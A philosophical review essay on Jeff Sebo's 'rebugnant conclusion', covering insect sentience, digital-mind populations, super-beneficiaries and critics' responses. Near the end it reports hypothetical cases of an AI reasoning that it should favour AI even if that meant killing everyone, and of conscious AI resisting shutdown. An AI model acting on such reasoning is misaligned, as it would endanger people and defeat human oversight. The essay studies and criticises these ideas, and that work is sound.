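Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, sets a threshold without specifying a numerical probability. In his book *The Edge of Sentience*, which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review, he calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be rich enough for people to identify what could harm the being and to design precautions. All adult vertebrates and all adult insects qualify. Birch instead classes nematodes, spiders, snails and insect larvae as "investigation priorities", and he considers the idea that plants or bacteria are sentient speculative.

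Birch's line keeps nematodes, Sebo's own example of Pascal's bugging, out of the calculation for now, but it does not block the rebugnant conclusion, because adult insects still count. It might even make that conclusion harder to avoid. Many of the insects that die young are larvae, and if larvae did not count, much of the insect suffering would drop out of the calculation. But Birch says only that the evidence is too weak so far, not that larvae feel nothing, so a utilitarian cannot simply ignore their possible pain.

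Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that Birch draws the line between sentience candidates and investigation priorities in the right place. He counts adult insects as candidates because they have a central complex, a brain structure not fully developed in larvae. But several leading theories link consciousness to connections across a network rather than to any one region. Birch describes his decision as a judgment call. Some investigation priorities might be just as sentient as the candidates but less well studied, so a few good experiments could move nematodes across the line. His test is therefore useful for deciding policy with limited evidence, but it gives utilitarians no reason to think that a small chance of sentience is worth nothing.

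Precaution can also give extra weight to the beings that are counted. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong explain, someone who goes by expected value will give up one unit to avoid a one per cent chance of losing 1,000, because the expected loss is ten. Someone more strictly cautious might give up ten units to avoid a one per cent chance of losing 500, although the expected loss is only five. If utilitarians treated insects that way, insects would count for more than they do in Sebo's multiplication. In his 2025 book *The Moral Circle*, Sebo is neutral between the two approaches.

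### Whether the practical limits hold

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong test Sebo's reasons for favouring humans with a runaway trolley. You must steer it towards either a stranger from another country or two ants, perhaps from your own garden. Sebo's usual reasons do not apply, since you have no special relationship with the stranger and can save the ants just as easily. The reviewers then combine four ideas that *The Moral Circle* treats as possibly true: insects matter morally, every being that matters has an equal stake in life, value adds up across individuals, and equal interests count equally in every species. Together, these ideas imply that you should steer towards the human. The reviewers acknowledge that the combination may not be a serious possibility even if each idea is.

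Sebo's 2023 paper does not have this implication, because it assumes that an ant can probably feel much less than a human. Suppose an ant has a millionth of a human's capacity for welfare and one year left to live, the stranger has forty years left, and all of them would be equally happy relative to their capacity. You should then save the stranger from the trolley unless there are more than 40 million ants on the other track, or about 130 million if ants have a 30 per cent chance of being sentient. Some number of ants would still outweigh him. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong complain that Sebo never says in *The Moral Circle* how to choose between a stranger and ten million ants.

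The reviewers also question the paper's practical limits. They say the protection these limits give humans is contingent, because it depends on facts that could change, and temporary, because Sebo does not expect the best future population to consist of beings like us. They wonder whether his ideal world might have a few humans in protective suits looking after a huge ecosystem of flourishing microbes.

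O'Brien thinks that the practical limits have already failed in part. Early death is mainly a problem for wild animals, and a breeder can prevent it by controlling how many young are born and feeding them properly. People also have a fair idea of what a good life involves for small mammals. Sebo's point about tractability may therefore be a reason to delay creating insects, but not mice. O'Brien adds that saving a person's life today could lower total welfare if that person eats factory-farmed meat, and that many people will have no effect on humanity's long-term future. Sebo's argument mainly needs the claim that we should keep humanity going, and these points count less against that than against helping particular people.

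Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find Sebo's advice too mild for his principles. If fish and insects together matter far more than humans, they argue, then asking people to make some sacrifices while still meeting their own needs is like advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves a little less often. They suspect he is partly trying not to lose his readers. But they do not endorse the radical alternative either. They agree that if several widely held principles are correct, humans would lose most of their priority. One of them, they do not say which, is tempted to accept that result, while the other would rather replace or qualify the principles.

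Sebo's paper came out three years before the essay, so it doesn't answer the objection directly, but we can infer a reply from it. He could accept that the protection is contingent and temporary. Utilitarians protect anyone's interests only so far as doing so produces the most welfare, and Sebo says that humans may be permitted to put themselves first in the near future but not in the far future. He thinks utilitarians should accept a growing responsibility to live in service of very different beings, even if that is hard to accept. He also asks for more than the reviewers' comparison suggests. He wants people to prioritise insects much more than they do now, and more again in the near future. He argues that helping small animals today is part of how humanity will learn to treat other beings better.

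In the trolley case, Sebo could appeal to the mixed theory of rights and welfare that he recommends in practice. People who were ready to trade a stranger's life for enough ants would probably make terrible decisions in other situations, so a utilitarian has good reason to want them to save the stranger without counting the ants. That habit would protect the stranger in almost any real case. But those who believe we owe the rescue to the stranger himself will think the habit's usefulness is the wrong reason to save him.

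## Populations of AI systems and the writing on digital minds

Sebo's practical case for putting humans first depends largely on what humanity could do for a much bigger future population, and his AI scenario describes what that population might consist of. He supposes that humanity survives climate change and other near-term threats. The Earth should then stay habitable for at least a billion years, which is plenty of time to learn to live elsewhere. After that, people might have billions of years to spread sentient life through the universe.

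Sebo considers two ways to create many more happy beings. The biological approach is to build space stations or make other planets habitable, and fill them with happy animals, including humans or their descendants. The artificial approach is to build large solar-powered networks of minds that can feel pleasure. Sebo thinks the artificial approach could plausibly support far more minds and give them much better lives. He imagines that utilitarians would start with a mixture, if only to reduce the risk of extinction and to have someone oversee the expansion, but might later concentrate on artificial minds.

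Sebo gives no figures for this scenario. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for each human month. If a digital mind's life were as good as a human's, the digital minds would have more expected welfare as long as their chance of being sentient was above one in 120, or about 0.8 per cent. If each had only a tenth of a human's welfare, the chance would have to be above about 8 per cent. Large numbers can thus make up for doubts about sentience, as they did with microbes, but how much doubt they can make up for depends on how much energy each mind needs.

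Sebo says the scenario might not fit the pattern of the rebugnant conclusion, in which each member of the larger population has less welfare. Artificial minds might have either a lower or a higher capacity for welfare than biological ones. In 2026 he told Vox that AI systems might come to have the most welfare both in total and on average. Someone who rejects totalism because it puts quantity before quality could not object to such a population on that ground, and would need another objection, for example that its members are not human.

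As with insects, the conclusion follows only if the minds are happy. Designers might be able to make them happier than evolved minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution gave humans pleasure only where it helped them reproduce, and that hunger and boredom limit it. They also suggest why human pains can be more intense than human pleasures: a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal adds nearly as many. Engineers could in principle build minds without these limits, though they would first have to know what makes a machine feel pleasure.

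Economic pressure might also make happy digital lives less likely. Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners could immediately replace an obsolete mind with a copy of the newest one, so a digital population might contain a huge number of short lives. Many insects also die early, but a hedonist would judge the two cases differently, because painless deletion doesn't reduce total pleasure if the replacement is just as happy, whereas an insect that starves may suffer.

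### Many small minds or a few enormous ones

Sebo expects that the best future population would be unlike ours, with either many more, much smaller beings or far fewer, much larger ones, who would be like Nozick's utility monsters.

Shulman and Bostrom had already made nearly the same argument. Sebo does not cite their paper, although he cites two others by Bostrom. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether a mind's welfare grows faster or more slowly than the cost of building it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people can afford 1,000 human-sized minds with one unit of welfare each. For the same price, they could build a million minds that each cost a thousandth as much, or one mind that costs 1,000 times as much. The table gives the total welfare of each population.

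| Welfare of a mind that costs 1,000 times as much | A million small minds | 1,000 human-sized minds | One giant mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as great | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 times as great | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 times as great | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Human-sized minds do best only if the relationship changes at around our size. If welfare followed the bottom row up to the human scale and the top row beyond it, the small minds would have a total of 100, as would the giant, while the human-sized minds would have 1,000. Shulman and Bostrom find this coincidence somewhat unlikely from an impartial point of view, though less so if our concept of well-being is based on human experience. They add that even if human size were ideal, the human brain would probably not be the ideal design, since much of the cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people seem to be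 just as aware as anyone else.

This is a good reason to doubt that human minds are exactly the best size, but the best size could still be close to ours. Very small minds are also less likely to be sentient, so expected welfare might peak at some intermediate size where sentience becomes likely, perhaps that of the contented mice in O'Brien's imagined world. Nobody knows where the peak would be for digital minds, or whether there would be only one.

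A small artificial mind might also have a large capacity for welfare. In Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, from which Schwitzgebel took his yayflies, a character suggests modelling a yayfly's consciousness on a computer and multiplying the intensity of its pleasure by a trillion trillion trillion trillion. If the original insect had a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime, the simulated one would have as much as 10⁴² human lifetimes, making it a utility monster with a mind as simple as a gnat's. Sebo's assumption that larger brains tend to have a greater capacity for welfare is plausible for animals, but it may not apply to minds that people can design.

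Shulman and Bostrom prefer the term "super-beneficiary" to "utility monster", and define it as a being superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that they seem to confuse individuals with groups. Their first reason for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds can multiply quickly, but this makes the minds matter more as a group without making any one of them better at turning resources into its own well-being. Sebo distinguishes large populations from individual super-beneficiaries. The difference matters most to people who reject adding up small benefits across individuals. They can put one human before a billion tiny minds, but they still need an answer for a single mind that would gain far more from a resource than a human.

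### What happens once digital minds exist

Sebo's scenario is about which minds to create. Shulman and Bostrom also ask what humans would owe to super-beneficiaries that already existed. On the view that we should make existing people happy but need not create more happy people, humans have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and may have a duty not to if they would harm existing humans. But that view gives no reason to disregard super-beneficiaries once they exist. Shulman and Bostrom write that on a simple utilitarian view, humans should then transfer all resources to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful.

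They argue that ordinary political principles could cause trouble too. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income because AI has taken their jobs, and digital minds have an equal claim to it. If digital minds multiply fast enough, an equal payment will fall below what a human needs to live on. If the government instead tries to benefit everyone equally, most of the money will go to digital minds, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year. Equal voting rights would also give them control of the government. This is an example of how Sebo's problem could extend beyond utilitarianism, as he claims it does.

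Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. If AI made the world a million times richer, humans would still have 100 times what they have now. For a totalist, the compromise would be about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything.

A strict maximiser would still object to leaving humans 0.01 per cent. If the universe could support 10²⁰ happy digital minds, the human share could support 10¹⁶ of them, more than a million times the present human population. Classical utilitarians therefore need a further reason to accept the deal. Shulman and Bostrom offer several, including the chance that utilitarianism is wrong and the value of avoiding conflict. These are close to Sebo's reasons for recommending a mixed theory in practice.

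It would also be hard to make the deal last when humans were vastly outnumbered. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it, but they worry about engineering anyone's preferences to secure their consent. They are more comfortable with limits on reproduction. They argue that societies would probably restrict human reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. They compare protecting humans to protecting other minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

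### From total welfare to a realistic possibility

In his later work on AI, Sebo mostly addresses the more modest question of which systems deserve any moral consideration. In the same year as *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long published *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030*. They argue that humans should give some consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. They treat one in a thousand as non-negligible, which is 100,000 times higher than the one in a hundred million that Sebo called the real test for utilitarians. Their argument therefore does not depend on the tiny probabilities behind Pascal's bugging.

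*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will soon be conscious or "robustly agentic", which roughly means able to set and pursue goals through their own planning and reasoning. Long and Sebo wrote it with eight colleagues, including Jonathan Birch and David Chalmers. They want AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

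The 2024 report keeps the idea that people should act before they are certain, but it drops hedonism and the utilitarian focus on total welfare. A hedonist has no reason to care about an agent that feels nothing, whereas the report takes seriously the view that agency might be enough for moral status. Sebo made a similarly broad case to 80,000 Hours, saying that AI systems might be conscious, sentient, agential or significant in some other way.

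*The Moral Circle* (2025) returns to questions about very large populations, such as whether to send microbes to other planets or create virtual worlds full of digital minds. In the book, Sebo stays neutral between expected value and precaution and writes for readers who hold many different moral theories, whereas the 2023 paper adopts utilitarianism and follows its implications as far as they go.

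If an AI system deserves some consideration, we still have to decide how much it deserves compared with a human. Bob Fischer and Sebo address that problem in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* (2024). A "substrate" is the material that a mind runs on. They argue that people may soon need to compare the welfare of biological and artificial beings, and that this will be difficult because the two have less in common than humans and other animals do. They are cautiously optimistic that some comparisons will be possible. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* relies on such comparisons and assumes, without arguing for it, that they can be made.

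The more modest standard therefore mostly postpones the conflict between humans and AI systems. A company could follow every recommendation in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* without deciding whose interests come first. But if a system deserves even a little consideration and the company runs a billion copies of it, someone will eventually have to decide whether the copies' small claims to consideration add up to a large one.

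### How other writers have responded

Few people who write about digital minds have engaged directly with *The Rebugnant Conclusion*. The published paper's cover page lists 16 citing articles across all fields. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss its central idea, but in a review essay on three books, including *The Moral Circle*. They observe that even deep ecologists, who have long wanted to make humans less central, do not usually go so far as to exterminate humanity in favour of microbes or "ecstatic supercomputers".

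The neuroscientist Erik Hoel cites the paper in a single sentence of *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), writing that utilitarian philosophers have proposed prioritising bugs over humans. This omits Sebo's condition that the bugs have more welfare. Hoel worries that an AI system might accept utilitarianism, regard itself as a utility monster and conclude that it should favour AI even if that meant killing everyone. He says this would be "an actual alignment success", because the system would be doing what it had concluded was morally right.

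Sebo's practical limits offer only partial protection against such a system. They depend heavily on humans' limited knowledge of other minds and limited ability to help them, and a more capable agent might have neither limitation. Sebo's other reasons for restraint, such as the value of respecting rights, would still apply, but the agent might not find them convincing.

Hoel proposes building AI that is as unlikely as possible to be conscious on any theory. One of his models is a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output and has almost no internal activity that a theory of consciousness could apply to. He argues that if AI systems knew they were not conscious, they would have no selfish moral reason to resist being shut down, and that humans would remain the ones who matter.

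This would help with the problem of AI utility monsters, but it would not make utilitarianism safe for humans. A utilitarian AI that felt nothing could still decide that insects matter more than humans, or that it should fill the universe with other minds that feel pleasure. A very small chance of consciousness would not satisfy Sebo's utilitarian either. If a new design cut the chance from one in a hundred to one in a billion, ten million times as many systems would have the same expected welfare as before. Hoel leaves open whether a system's "potential" for consciousness needs to be turned into a probability.

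Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue against giving AI systems legal personhood. They hold that a natural person needs a unified, lasting consciousness that includes good and bad experiences. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that their swarm-like nature would make any consciousness they had the wrong kind for personhood. They also oppose giving AI systems the kind of legal status that companies have, because they expect any rights to lead to more. Hoel's example is that AI systems, if given the vote, would quickly outnumber human voters because they can be copied.

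Hoel and Aguirre also discuss utility monsters, but their case against personhood does not answer Sebo's argument. A classical utilitarian counts an ant's pleasure without considering the ant a person. Similarly, a large number of brief, disconnected experiences could contain more pleasure than all of humanity, even if they gave rise to no claim to a vote. And even if Sebo is right about total welfare, it does not follow that AI systems should have legal rights, since a utilitarian would grant those only if doing so had good consequences.

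Copying also makes minds harder to count. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel considers "fission-fusion monsters", imagined AI persons who can divide and merge at will. If a mind with 100 units of pleasure split into 100 minds with one unit each, the total would stay the same but the average would fall from 100 units to one. An AI system could therefore change its ranking by average welfare without anyone feeling better or worse, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle priorities that way, but not for totalists.

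Other critics worry more about what utilitarians in the AI industry might do. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that some of them imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, fears that they will persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing, which would become a pretext for neglecting human needs. As an extreme example of such thinking, Torres describes an xAI employee, since fired by Elon Musk, who argued that people should accept their fate if a "worthy successor" killed them for their atoms.

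Sebo's artificial approach would produce much the same cosmos that Hendrycks fears, but Sebo's reasoning counts against risking human extinction to reach it. If humanity died out before building any happy artificial minds, a utilitarian would count the absence of those minds as a loss, in addition to the loss of humanity. That argument becomes much weaker once AI systems can carry on without human help.
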